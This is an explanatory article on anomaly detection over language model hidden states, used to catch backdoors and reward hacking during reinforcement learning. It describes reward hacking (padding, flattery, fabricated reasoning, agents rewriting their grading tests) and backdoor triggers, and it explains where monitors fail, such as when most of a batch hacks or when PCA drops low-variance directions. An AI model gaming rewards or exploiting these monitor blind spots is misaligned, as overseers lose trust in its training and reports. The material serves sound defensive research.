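# Projecting language model hidden states into low-dimensional spaces for anomaly detection

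## Hidden states, rollouts and what counts as an anomaly

Anomaly detection on hidden states uses the numbers a language model computes while producing outputs to identify unusual ones. A detector compresses those numbers into fewer dimensions and measures how far each output departs from examples of normal behaviour. Security researchers use such detectors to look for triggers that an attacker has planted in a model. They are also used during training to catch responses that earn a high score without deserving it.

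When a model learns mathematics by reinforcement learning, it writes many solutions to each problem, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the matching solutions more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes generating 8,192 outputs in each sampling phase, with a limit of 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) per output for most of the run. If a few dozen of those outputs each contain two errors that cancel out, the program still gives them full marks. Nobody reads 8,192 solutions at every phase, and someone who did would miss some of the errors, because a bad argument can have the same layout, tone and conclusion as a sound one. The hope is that the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally, can separate sound solutions from flawed ones using little enough compute to run at every training step.

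### What a hidden state is

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token, called the hidden state. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the last layer's hidden state. Each layer adds two contributions to the vector, one from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a small network that works on each token separately. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), which tests whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, uses the state at the output of each layer, after both additions. Because of attention, the state at the final token of a response depends on the whole prompt and the whole response, which makes it a natural input for a detector.

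The length of the vector, called its width, is fixed for each model. The published configuration of Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family, gives a width of 2,048 and 28 layers. Alibaba lists a width of 2,560 and 36 layers for the larger Qwen3-4B.

A 500-token answer from Qwen3-1.7B produces 500 × 28 × 2,048 hidden-state values (tokens × layers × dimensions), or about 28.7 million. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) records the state at every layer for every token in half precision, which at two bytes per value takes about 57 megabytes per answer. *GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used batches of 1,536 answers for this model on mathematics and kept only the last layer's state at the final token of each answer. In half precision, those vectors would take about 6 megabytes per batch, whereas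 storing every state for 1,536 answers of 500 tokens would take about 88 gigabytes.

### One step of reinforcement learning

The policy is the model being trained, and a rollout is one complete response that it generates for a prompt. For a model that acts as an agent, a rollout is a whole sequence of actions, while DeepSeek uses the word for an entire sampling phase. At the start of a training step, the policy generates several rollouts for each prompt. Each rollout then receives a reward, which is a single number. On problems with checkable answers, a program can assign the reward, typically 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. For open-ended dialogue, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a separate model trained on human preferences to score responses. Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per prompt in mathematics and 8 in dialogue.

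The reward alone does not fix how hard to push. An answer worth 1 means little if all its siblings also got 1. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ for a group of $G$ rollouts, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

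Suppose four rollouts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, the variance is (0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625) / 4 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. Whatever the reward was for, GRPO also clips the ratio between a response's new and old probability to limit the benefit of moving the policy far in a single update.

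The formula gives a lone success in a group of $G$ rollouts an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$. For 16 rollouts, that is 3.87, while each failure gets about −0.26. If the lone success was a fluke, it still gets by far the largest weight in its group, and its mistaken steps are reinforced as strongly as its sound ones.

The other property is that the division removes the scale of the rewards. If the four rewards were 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, the advantages would still be 1.73 and −0.58. A reward model's slight bias toward bulleted lists can thus produce as strong a push as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (2026) credits Liu and colleagues with identifying biases that come from this scaling, and with a variant, Dr. GRPO, meant to address them. Subtracting the mean without dividing would give the highest-scoring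 response an advantage of 0.75 in the first group and 0.015 in the second. When all rewards in a group are equal, the formula becomes zero over zero, and *ReMaRL* (2026) shows the usual remedy, which is to add a small constant to the standard deviation.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaining high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the intended task. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, write $r^*(x,y)$ for what the developers actually want from output $y$ on prompt $x$, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the proxy that training uses in its place. The gap between them is

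$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$$

Under the survey's definition, hacking occurs when optimisation systematically shifts the policy towards outputs that score high on $\tilde r$ while $r^*$ falls. Early in training, $\tilde r$ and $r^*$ tend to rise together. Later, the policy produces kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and the proxy $\tilde r$ stops tracking their quality. The survey's examples include padding, flattery, invented reasoning that ends in a checkable answer, and agents that rewrite the tests that grade them.

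Programmatic checks help with some of this. DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit neural reward models in large-scale training. It still needed reward models for general tasks. In the final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking. But Wang and colleagues point out that a program that checks only the final answer can't distinguish a rigorous derivation from a guess with a fabricated justification.

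Guessing becomes hacking if repeated reward teaches the policy to guess and to make the guess look like a reasoned answer. A single lucky guess is not hacking, because the policy has exploited nothing. Lucky guesses appear in a few rollouts of a mostly sound batch, whereas an established hack may appear in most of the batch. A detector that takes the majority of the batch as normal will then probably treat the hack as normal.

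### Three things that researchers call anomalous

In the oldest sense of the word, a prompt is anomalous if it is unlike the model's training data. Examples are a legal contract given to a model trained on school mathematics, or text in a language that was rare in that data. The model's answer may still be correct, but its performance on familiar inputs may not predict its behaviour on this one.

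Mechanistic anomaly detection examines how a model produced an output. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier with a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker has trained into it. The classifier may answer "airplane" because the picture has the features of an airplane, or because it contains a checkerboard patch that triggers the rule. The label alone doesn't show which happened. The defender starts with a trusted set, examples on which the model is known to behave normally, and asks whether the model produced a new output in the same way as its outputs on those examples.

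In reinforcement learning, the anomaly can also be a mismatch between a rollout and its reward. The prompt may be ordinary and the policy may have behaved as usual, but the reward is too high or too low for the rollout's quality, so the update pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Examples include reward hacking, lucky guesses and grading errors.

A detector built for one kind of anomaly can miss the others entirely. The clearest case is a grading bug that turns a reward of 0 into a reward of 1. The policy has already produced the response, so the bug doesn't change its hidden state, and a score can only detect the error if it also uses the reward. GeoAlign, the method of Zhou and colleagues, does this by comparing the direction from a lower-reward rollout to a higher-reward one with the batch's shared direction. Padding is a similar problem for a mechanistic detector. If a policy writes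 long answers by its normal process because the reward model scores long answers higher, there is no unusual mechanism to find. An unfamiliar prompt can also lead to a correct answer with a correct reward, in which case removing the rollout only loses useful data.

A detector can also seem to find one kind of anomaly when it is actually finding another. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) studied models trained to answer correctly for one named character and by a faulty rule for another. When they replaced the two fixed names with a range of names, detection got worse or did not improve on every dataset but one. The earlier detectors had apparently succeeded partly by picking up on an unfamiliar name in the prompt.

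Keenan and colleagues offer what they call preliminary evidence that different kinds of anomaly can be distinguished. Backdoored, adversarial (deliberately perturbed) and unfamiliar images form separate clusters in their plot for one backdoored image classifier. The plot uses correlations between losses as the model's weights vary, not hidden states, so it doesn't establish that a hidden-state detector could tell the three apart.

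### From a hidden state to a flag

Detectors that work on hidden states differ a great deal in detail, but they go through the same five steps.

1. **Read.** Choose a layer and a token position, and record the hidden state $h$ there, a vector of $d$ numbers.
2. **Project.** Apply a function, the projector, that maps $h$ to a vector $z$ with fewer dimensions. The projector can be fixed or learned. Its purpose is to keep what bears on the anomaly and lose variation in topic, wording and style.
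3. **Score.** Compute a number $s(z)$ that grows as $z$ departs from the reference set, the examples that define normal behaviour.
4. **Set a threshold.** Flag the rollout if $s(z)$ exceeds a cut-off $\tau$.
5. **Act.** Drop the flagged rollout, replace it, reduce its weight in the update, or have a person look at it.

Some methods combine hidden states before projecting them. GeoAlign, for example, subtracts one rollout's state from another's. InfoRM, a reward-modelling method from 2024, scores responses by their distance from the responses the policy gave before reinforcement learning. With either method, if the chosen layer contains no information that separates sound rollouts from unsound ones, a better score or threshold can't recover it.

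### Measuring how well a detector works

At a given threshold, a detector's recall is the share of real anomalies it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of normal examples it flags. Suppose 16 rollouts in a batch of 1,536 have misleading rewards, and a detector flags 12 of them along with 76 of the 1,520 normal ones. Its recall is 12/16, or 75%, and its false positive rate is 76/1,520, or 5%. Even with a false positive rate this low, 76 of the 88 flags are wrong, because normal rollouts are so much more common. Whether this is acceptable depends on what is done with the flagged rollouts. Replacing 76 good rollouts may do little harm, but sending 88 cases to a human reviewer at every step would be impractical.

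Lowering the threshold can raise both recall and the false positive rate, but never lowers either. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores above a randomly chosen normal example, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two anomalies score 5 and 3 and three normal examples score 4, 2 and 1, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

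In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) report AUROC to avoid picking a threshold. They note that in practice someone has to pick one by weighing the harm of false alarms against the harm of misses, and that this may be difficult when the reference set holds only easy questions, since a truthful answer to a hard question should also count as normal. Picking a threshold is similarly difficult for a policy in training, because its normal responses keep changing. AUROC also gives equal weight to every pair of normal and anomalous examples, though some pairs may matter more than others. When anomalies are rare, performance at very low false positive rates matters most, and two detectors with the same AUROC can differ a lot there.

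An unsupervised anomaly score needs only normal examples. Mallen and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to features from trusted, easy examples and used distance from its centre as the score. A classifier also needs labelled anomalies, and learns a boundary between the two groups. With those labels, it can learn to ignore variation unrelated to the fault, which an unsupervised score will flag, such as a correct proof by a rare method. But a classifier covers only the kinds of fault in its labelled examples. Johnston and colleagues tried a probe trained to separate common misconceptions from correct statements. They modelled it on a probe that had worked well on models trained to misbehave on a trigger, but found it much less discriminative on their own models. This is a serious limitation for detecting reward hacking, because a damaging hack may be one that nobody has labelled.

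GeoAlign falls between the two. Its projector learns from labels, but they indicate only which of two rollouts earned more reward, not whether either is anomalous.

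## Choosing the hidden state to read and the reference to compare it with

### The policy's state or the reward model's

When a reward model supplies the reward, a detector can use the hidden states of either language model, those the policy computes as it writes each response or those the reward model computes as it reads the response.

The policy's hidden states are part of the computation that produced the response, so they are the natural place to look for a backdoor or another unusual mechanism. But training changes the policy's weights at every step. The same text can have different hidden states at steps 100 and 1,000, so a mean computed early in training may not describe normal text later. GeoAlign uses the policy's hidden states and avoids this problem by comparing only rollouts from the same batch.

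A reward model's weights normally stay fixed while the policy trains, so responses from different steps remain comparable. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a vector inside InfoRM, a reward model trained to keep the information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest. Hacked responses stood out in that space, but the same pattern did not appear in a standard reward model. Reading the last layer of whatever reward model is available therefore probably isn't enough. A policy can hack a reward model because the model scores some bad responses as good, and if the hidden state has lost the difference between good and bad responses, it can't reveal the hacking. On tasks where a program checks the answer, there is no reward model to read.

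### The layer

EleutherAI, which ran the experiments on quirky models, plotted hidden states from several layers of one that answered questions about city populations. At layer 1, the states formed clusters that matched none of the distinctions the researchers were tracking. At layer 16, the direction of greatest variation separated normal answers from those that followed the faulty rule, and by layer 28 the clusters were further apart.

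The detection scores are just as sensitive to the choice of layer. On the population questions, Mahalanobis distance gave an average AUROC of 0.635 when each layer was a separate detector. Aggregating the scores across layers gave an AUROC of 1.000. Aggregation helped much less on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, where it raised the AUROC from 0.546 to 0.568.

Picking the single best layer is difficult. An isolation forest, which scores a point by how easily random splits separate it from the rest, averaged an AUROC of 0.697 across layers on the population questions and reached 0.971 at layer 13. But the researchers chose layer 13 because it had the highest average AUROC across their datasets, and calculating that requires labelled anomalies, which someone watching for an unknown hack doesn't have. Aggregating over layers avoids the choice and needs only modest extra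 storage. The final-token states from all 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B take about 176 megabytes for a batch of 1,536 answers, compared with 6 megabytes for one layer.

Zhou and colleagues varied the depth of GeoAlign's projector but not the layer or the token, so we can't tell from their results whether a middle layer would have worked better.

### The token

The final token's state is a single vector however long the response is. But nothing in the model's training requires it to summarise the response, and an error 3,000 tokens earlier may have little effect on it. Truncation alone may also make this state look unusual. Zhou and colleagues capped mathematics responses at 8,192 tokens, and a response that hits a cap stops in the middle of a sentence.

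The mean hidden state over all $T$ tokens of a response, $\bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_t$, suits anomalies that run through the whole text, such as a flattering tone, because averaging smooths out variation from word to word. It is a poor choice for brief anomalies because it dilutes them. If an agent rewrites a test in 20 tokens of a 2,000-token rollout, and the hidden states of those tokens shift by a vector $v$, the mean shifts by only $0.01v$.

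A detector can also score every token and combine the scores. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) describes a monitor that does this, tested on models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families. They fine-tuned one version of each model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained classifiers to tell the two versions' hidden states apart. The classifiers gave each token a probability of hacking at each of the last four layers. The monitor averaged these probabilities over the model's written reasoning, or over the whole answer when there was no reasoning, and flagged the response if the average reached 0.5.

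The signal's timing depended on the model. In Llama it was high early in the reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. Falcon's timing varied with the share of hacking examples in its fine-tuning data. These patterns held for reasoning lengths from 64 to 512 tokens. A detector that read only the end of the reasoning would therefore measure Qwen's signal near its peak and Llama's after it had declined. However, the classifiers learned to recognise a fine-tuned version of a model, so the signal they track over time may partly reflect fine-tuning rather than hacking itself.

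### Length and very large coordinates

Long and short responses are hard to compare once their tokens are combined. A sum grows with length, while a mean is noisier for short responses, so a short answer can look anomalous merely because it is short. If token states varied independently, means over 25 tokens would scatter four times as widely as means over 400, but real token states are correlated, which changes the ratio. Using the highest token score makes long responses more likely to be flagged. If each normal token has an independent 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, a normal response is flagged 9.5% of the time at 100 tokens and 63% of the time at 1,000 tokens.

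A few coordinates can make this much worse. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a handful of values in a hidden state can be thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value averaged about 2,557 across inputs (standard deviation 141), while a value of median size was about 0.2 (standard deviation 0.3). *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes these large values as pervasive.

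In LLaMA2-7B these values appear in two fixed coordinates, at the first token of the input and at the first full stop or line break. If a mean includes the first token, the value of 2,557 adds 25.6 to its coordinate's mean over 100 tokens and 2.6 over 1,000. Both numbers are much larger than 0.2, so the distance between the two pooled vectors mostly reflects the difference in input length. If a single affected token is read instead, one coordinate would account for about 98% of the expected squared Euclidean distance from the mean. That coordinate has a variance of 141² = 19,881, whereas 4,000 ordinary coordinates with a standard deviation of 0.3 have a combined variance of 360.

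Timkey and van Schijndel proposed a simple repair in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), after finding that a few coordinates dominated cosine similarity between word representations. It is to standardise each coordinate $j$:

$$z_j = \frac{h_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

In a detector, $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate $j$ over the reference set. How much standardising changes the similarities depends on the data. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) reports the rank correlation between LLaMA2 similarities before and after standardising. In three settings the order barely changed, with correlations between 0.927 and 0.960, but in the fourth the correlation was 0.650.

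Standardising cuts a large coordinate's weight to one among thousands, but it does not remove the effect of length on that coordinate. Leaving the affected tokens or coordinates out of the pool removes more of the effect and probably loses little. When Sun and colleagues set the massive values in LLaMA2-7B to their averages, mean accuracy on five benchmarks went from 68.95% to 68.94%, so the variation in those values between inputs hardly affected the model's accuracy. Setting them to zero cut accuracy to 36.75%, but a detector works on a copy of the hidden state, so leaving them out there does not change the model. The last layers are also less affected, since in LLaMA2-7B the massive values stay nearly constant from layer 2 to layer 30 and then shrink.

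### Four references for normal behaviour

A fixed set of trusted examples defines normal as whatever people have checked and approved. A major advantage is that a hack that appears later can't become part of the set. However, the set becomes outdated as the policy improves. If the policy learns a shorter proof technique halfway through training, it will produce correct solutions unlike any in the set, and the detector will flag them. Recomputing the hidden states of the trusted texts with the current policy corrects for the change in weights but not for the change in what good answers look like.

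The quirky-model experiments include an extreme version of this failure. Johnston and colleagues used easy questions as the trusted set and hard ones as the test. In the science question dataset SciQ, more than 99% of the trusted examples had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the test examples had the answer "false". Detectors on Mistral 7B averaged an AUROC of only 0.524 there. Detectors usually did well on datasets where normal and anomalous hidden states lay far apart, but on SciQ they did poorly despite a large separation. The hidden states apparently differed in a usable way, but the reference was in the wrong place to exploit the difference. Johnston and colleagues suggest the shift in labels as a possible cause.

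Responses from the SFT model are easier to collect, because nobody has to check them. InfoRM uses them as its reference, so normal means whatever the policy wrote before reinforcement learning could push it toward exploiting the reward. Any flaw already in those responses therefore counts as normal. Reinforcement learning is also supposed to change the responses. If it works, some of the distance from the SFT model is improvement, and the score alone can't separate that from hacking.

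The current batch never goes out of date as a reference, because the current policy generates it. With this reference, a normal rollout is one that is typical of the batch, whether or not the typical rollout is good.

Other rollouts for the same prompt give the narrowest reference. Much of the variation between hidden states comes from the prompt, because a geometry problem and a request for a poem lead to different vocabulary, topics and formats. Write the hidden state of rollout $k$ for prompt $i$ as $h_{i,k} = p_i + q_{i,k}$, where $p_i$ is the part that all rollouts for the prompt share and $q_{i,k}$ is particular to the rollout. Subtracting a second rollout $\ell$ gives

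$$h_{i,k} - h_{i,\ell} = q_{i,k} - q_{i,\ell}$$

and $p_i$ is gone. For example, two answers to the geometry problem might have states (50, 3) and (50, 1), and two poems (−20, 4) and (−20, 2). The four vectors are far apart, but both differences are (0, 2). The cancellation is exact only if the prompt's effect simply adds on. If quality shows up in a different direction for proofs than for poems, that difference survives the subtraction. The subtraction also doubles the variance of whatever noise the two rollouts don't share.

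This reference fails when most sibling rollouts share a flaw. If all 16 rollouts for a prompt use the same hack, none of them stands out. On a hard problem with one correct rollout and 15 failures, the correct one is the outlier. GeoAlign also uses the rewards, so it does not necessarily penalize a lone correct rollout for being an outlier, but it still depends on the batch majority.

### When most of the batch is hacking

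Suppose the projected vectors have a single coordinate, with a mean of 0 for sound rollouts and 10 for hacked ones, and a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The anomaly score is the distance from the batch mean, in units of the batch's standard deviation. If a share $p$ of the batch's rollouts are hacked, the batch mean is $10p$ and the variance is $1 + 100p(1-p)$.

| Share hacking | Batch mean | Batch standard deviation | Score at the centre of the sound group | Score at the centre of the hacked group |
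|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.40 | 0.21 | 3.96 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 2.85 |
| 60% | 6.0 | 5.00 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

When 5% of the rollouts are hacked, a threshold of 3 flags nearly all the hacked rollouts and none of the sound ones. At 60%, the same threshold flags nothing, and lowering it to 1 flags about 84% of the sound rollouts but only 16% of the hacked ones. A trainer that drops flagged rollouts would then remove mostly sound ones and help the hack spread.

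When hacked rollouts make up only 10% of the batch, a typical one already scores below 3, because the hacks increase the standard deviation used to compute the score. Replacing the mean and standard deviation with median-based estimates would delay the failure, at best until hacks make up half of the batch. With a reference of trusted or SFT responses centred on 0, the hacked group would score 10 whatever its share of the batch. Zhou and colleagues tested GeoAlign with corrupted rewards in at most 10% of rollouts, so their results don't cover hacks that make up most of the batch.

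### Online and offline detection

An online detector scores each example as it arrives, using only the reference set. An offline detector runs after a whole collection of untrusted examples has arrived and uses their statistics too, without knowing which are anomalous. Johnston and colleagues compare offline detection to collecting bad behaviour over time to reduce it, and online detection to catching bad behaviour the first time it occurs.

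The extra information helps if anomalies resemble one another. If untrusted examples vary a lot in a direction where trusted ones hardly vary, that direction is suspicious, even when no single example is extreme. EleutherAI's best average AUROC was 0.94 offline and 0.87 online. However, its quirky models had one faulty rule per dataset, which is a favourable case because there would be no shared direction to find if every anomaly were of a new kind.

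Offline detection is easier during reinforcement learning than in deployment because the trainer already has the full batch before it updates the policy, so waiting for the batch adds no delay. But if an agent's actions have effects outside the training environment, a flag at the end of the batch may come too late to prevent them.

### Too few examples for a covariance matrix

Mahalanobis distance needs the inverse of the reference set's covariance matrix. For $n$ examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with $d$ coordinates each and mean $\bar x$, the usual estimate is

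$$S = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar x)(x_i - \bar x)^\top$$

The $n$ centred vectors $x_i - \bar x$ sum to zero, so they span at most $n-1$ dimensions, and the rank of $S$ is at most $n-1$. A $d \times d$ matrix is invertible only if its rank is $d$, so $S$ has no inverse when $n \le d$. With Qwen3-1.7B's width of 2,048, a batch of 1,536 rollouts leaves at least 513 directions in which the estimated variance is zero. A group of 16 rollouts for one prompt gives a rank of at most 15.

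For one of their offline scores, Johnston and colleagues handled this by projecting the data onto the directions in which the trusted set varied. The calculation then works, but the detector ignores any departure in the remaining directions, where an anomaly may lie.

Shrinkage keeps every direction. It mixes $S$ with a matrix that has the same variance in all directions:

$$S_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,S + \lambda\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{d}\,I, \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1$$

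Here $\operatorname{tr}(S)/d$ is the average variance per coordinate and $I$ is the identity matrix. Three examples in four dimensions might give variances of 6, 2, 0 and 0 along the main directions of $S$. The average is 2, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the variances become 5.6, 2.0, 0.2 and 0.2, so the matrix now has an inverse. A departure of one unit adds 1/0.2 = 5 to the squared distance in a direction where the examples never varied, but only 0.18 in the direction where they varied most. A larger $\lambda$ makes these weights more equal, and at $\lambda = 1$ the score is ordinary Euclidean distance up to a constant factor. One way to choose $\lambda$ is to pick the value that best fits normal examples left out of the estimate.

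Shrinkage also makes standardising matter for Mahalanobis distance, because rescaling the coordinates leaves the distance unchanged only when $S$ is invertible and there is no shrinkage. In the LLaMA2-7B example, the one huge coordinate raises the average variance to about 5. Unless the detector standardises first, $\lambda = 0.1$ then adds about 0.5 to the variance of ordinary coordinates, far more than their own variance of 0.09.

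When $n$ is only slightly larger than $d$, the estimated variance is still far too small in some directions, and inverting the covariance matrix turns small departures in those directions into large scores. With 50 dimensions instead of 2,048, the same batch of 1,536 rollouts would supply about 30 examples per dimension.

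## Reducing the hidden state to fewer dimensions

### What projection is for

The simplest projector subtracts the reference mean $\mu$ from a hidden state $h$ and multiplies the result by a matrix $P$ with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, where $k$ is usually much smaller than $d$:

$$z = P(h - \mu)$$

One reason to project hidden states into fewer dimensions is that there are too few examples to estimate the full covariance matrix well. The matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries in 2,048 dimensions, but only 1,275 in 50 dimensions.

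Irrelevant dimensions would weaken a detector even if it used the exact covariance. When normal examples follow a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions, their squared Mahalanobis distance has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. Suppose an anomaly shifts the hidden state by five standard deviations in one direction and changes nothing else. The shift adds 25 to the squared distance on average. In 2,048 dimensions, normal scores have a mean of 2,048 and a standard deviation of 64, so the shift is only about 0.4 standard deviations. In 50 dimensions that include the shifted direction, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, so the same shift is 2.5 standard deviations.

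Projection also saves memory and computation. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026), which starts from the hidden states of every layer and token, notes that a full-size detector needs more of both, as well as more labelled data to avoid overfitting. It adds that a detector defined on one model's raw states doesn't transfer easily to another, because models differ in width and number of layers. The projection itself takes little computation, since mapping 1,536 vectors from 2,048 dimensions to 50 requires about 157 million multiplications, roughly a tenth of what Qwen3-1.7B needs to produce a single token.

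These benefits depend on keeping the right 50 dimensions, and the methods below differ mainly in how they choose them.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the reference set varies most. It subtracts the mean, computes the covariance matrix $S$, and finds the eigenvectors of $S$, which are the perpendicular unit vectors $u_i$ that satisfy

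$$S u_i = \lambda_i u_i$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the reference set along the eigenvector $u_i$. The projector keeps the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and the new coordinates are $z_i = u_i^\top (h - \mu)$. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) explains that these eigenvectors also span the $k$-dimensional linear subspace that reconstructs the reference examples with the least squared error.

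Practitioners often choose $k$ by keeping enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 95% or 99%. This rule can fail badly on hidden states unless the coordinates are standardised first. At the LLaMA2-7B tokens where one coordinate holds about 98% of the variance, a 95% rule would keep a single component that is almost exactly that coordinate.

PCA uses no labels, so it doesn't distinguish relevant from irrelevant variation. In EleutherAI's plots of the city-population questions at layer 16, the second component separated the easy trusted questions from the hard test questions, possibly because it tracked the logarithm of the city's population. A detector that keeps this component will tend to give hard questions high anomaly scores even when the model answers them normally.

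More seriously, PCA can discard low-variance directions in which a point is anomalous. Suppose the reference set has two uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero and standard deviations of 3 and 0.2. Point A at (6, 0) is two standard deviations from the mean, while point B at (0, 1) is five. These are also their Mahalanobis distances, so B is much more anomalous than A.

The variances are 9 and 0.04, so the first component explains 9/9.04, or 99.6%, of the total. Even a rule that retains 99% of the variance keeps only that component. A then projects to 6 and still scores 2. B, the most anomalous point before projection, projects to 0, the centre of the reference set, and gets the lowest possible score, 0.

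The lost information is still available in the residual, the part of $h - \mu$ that the kept components can't rebuild. With the kept eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix $C$, the squared residual is

$$r(h) = \lVert (h-\mu) - CC^\top (h-\mu) \rVert^2$$

*SubspaceAD* (2026), a method for finding defects in images, uses this residual as its anomaly score. The residual is 0 for A and 1 for B, compared with an average of 0.04 for normal points. The residual alone would therefore miss A and any other point that is extreme only along the kept components, so a detector also needs the point's position within the subspace.

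### How much of the signal lies in low-variance components

Two papers from 2020 tested image classifiers and found that anomalies mostly differ from normal examples along directions in which normal examples vary little. If they mostly differed along high-variance directions instead, PCA would lose little and B might be an artificial case.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, start from the fact that the squared distance splits into one term per principal component:

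$$M^2(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad y_i = u_i^\top(h-\mu)$$

For a normal example, each component adds about 1 to the sum, whatever its variance. A deviation of a given size adds far more along components with small $\lambda_i$. Summing over only a subset of components shows how much that subset contributes to detection.

One experiment tested how well the hidden states of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, could be used to detect images of house numbers. The first nine components, which held about 70% of the variance, gave an AUROC of 0.881. Components 10 to 512 gave 0.941, slightly more than the 0.939 from all 512. Yet a classifier using only the first nine was right 94.1% of the time, as good as one that used all 512, while one using the other 503 was right only 20.5% of the time. The components that mattered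 most for the model's task were therefore worse at revealing unfamiliar images. However, the comparison is between 503 components and nine, so part of the advantage in detection may come from using more components.

In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) ran a test that is less open to this objection. They looked for defects in photographs of manufactured objects and textures, using Mahalanobis distance on features from a network trained to classify everyday images. They kept either the components that explained most of the variance or only those that explained the last small fraction of it.

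| Components kept | AUROC, best single level | AUROC, sum over levels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.967 | 0.948 |
| Highest-variance, 99% of variance | 0.934 | 0.896 |
| Highest-variance, 95% of variance | 0.871 | 0.822 |
| Lowest-variance, 1% of variance | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Lowest-variance, 0.1% of variance | 0.945 | 0.955 |
| Lowest-variance, 0.01% of variance | 0.896 | 0.940 |

Dropping the components that held the last 1% of the variance reduced anomaly detection performance more than dropping those that held the first 99%. At the best level, about 16 of the 272 features held the lowest 0.01% of the variance, and they still detected anomalies better than the components that held 95% of it.

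PCA computes its components from normal examples only. How much normal examples vary in a direction is a poor predictor of how far anomalies deviate in it, and a modest deviation is easiest to detect where normal examples hardly vary.

However, a small reference set inflates the scores of new normal examples most along the low-variance components. Rippel and colleagues set a threshold from theory to give a false positive rate of 0.3%. On a smaller network, the actual rate was 5.8% with the high-variance components that PCA keeps, 13.5% with all components and 18.9% with only the low-variance ones. Recall rose in the same order, from 66.1% to 80.2% to 83.2%, so PCA brought the false positive rate closer to its target but missed more anomalies.

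The evidence from language models is mixed. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained linear classifiers on hidden states to separate factual answers from hallucinated ones (false or unsupported statements), using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. The direction between the average factual state and the average hallucinated state accounted for less than 3% of the variance. When they removed it, AUROC fell to 0.499, which is chance level. This resembles the image results, but 3% would be a lot for one of about 4,000 directions, which average 0.025% each. The direction may well lie mostly within the leading components. When Lee and colleagues reduced the states to 100 dimensions by singular value decomposition, which gives the principal components when the data are centred, the classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.929, compared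 with 0.952 on the full states.

Lee and colleagues also tried whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. Euclidean distance after whitening is the same as Mahalanobis distance before it. If low-variance directions carried most of the signal, whitening should help, but AUROC dropped from 0.952 to 0.790. They attribute the drop to amplified noise, and the sample sizes make this plausible. On TruthfulQA, one of the datasets, each training fold had about 3,300 examples for roughly 4,000 dimensions, so some of the variances that whitening equalises were estimated as zero. The experiment therefore mainly shows that using low-variance directions without enough data is risky.

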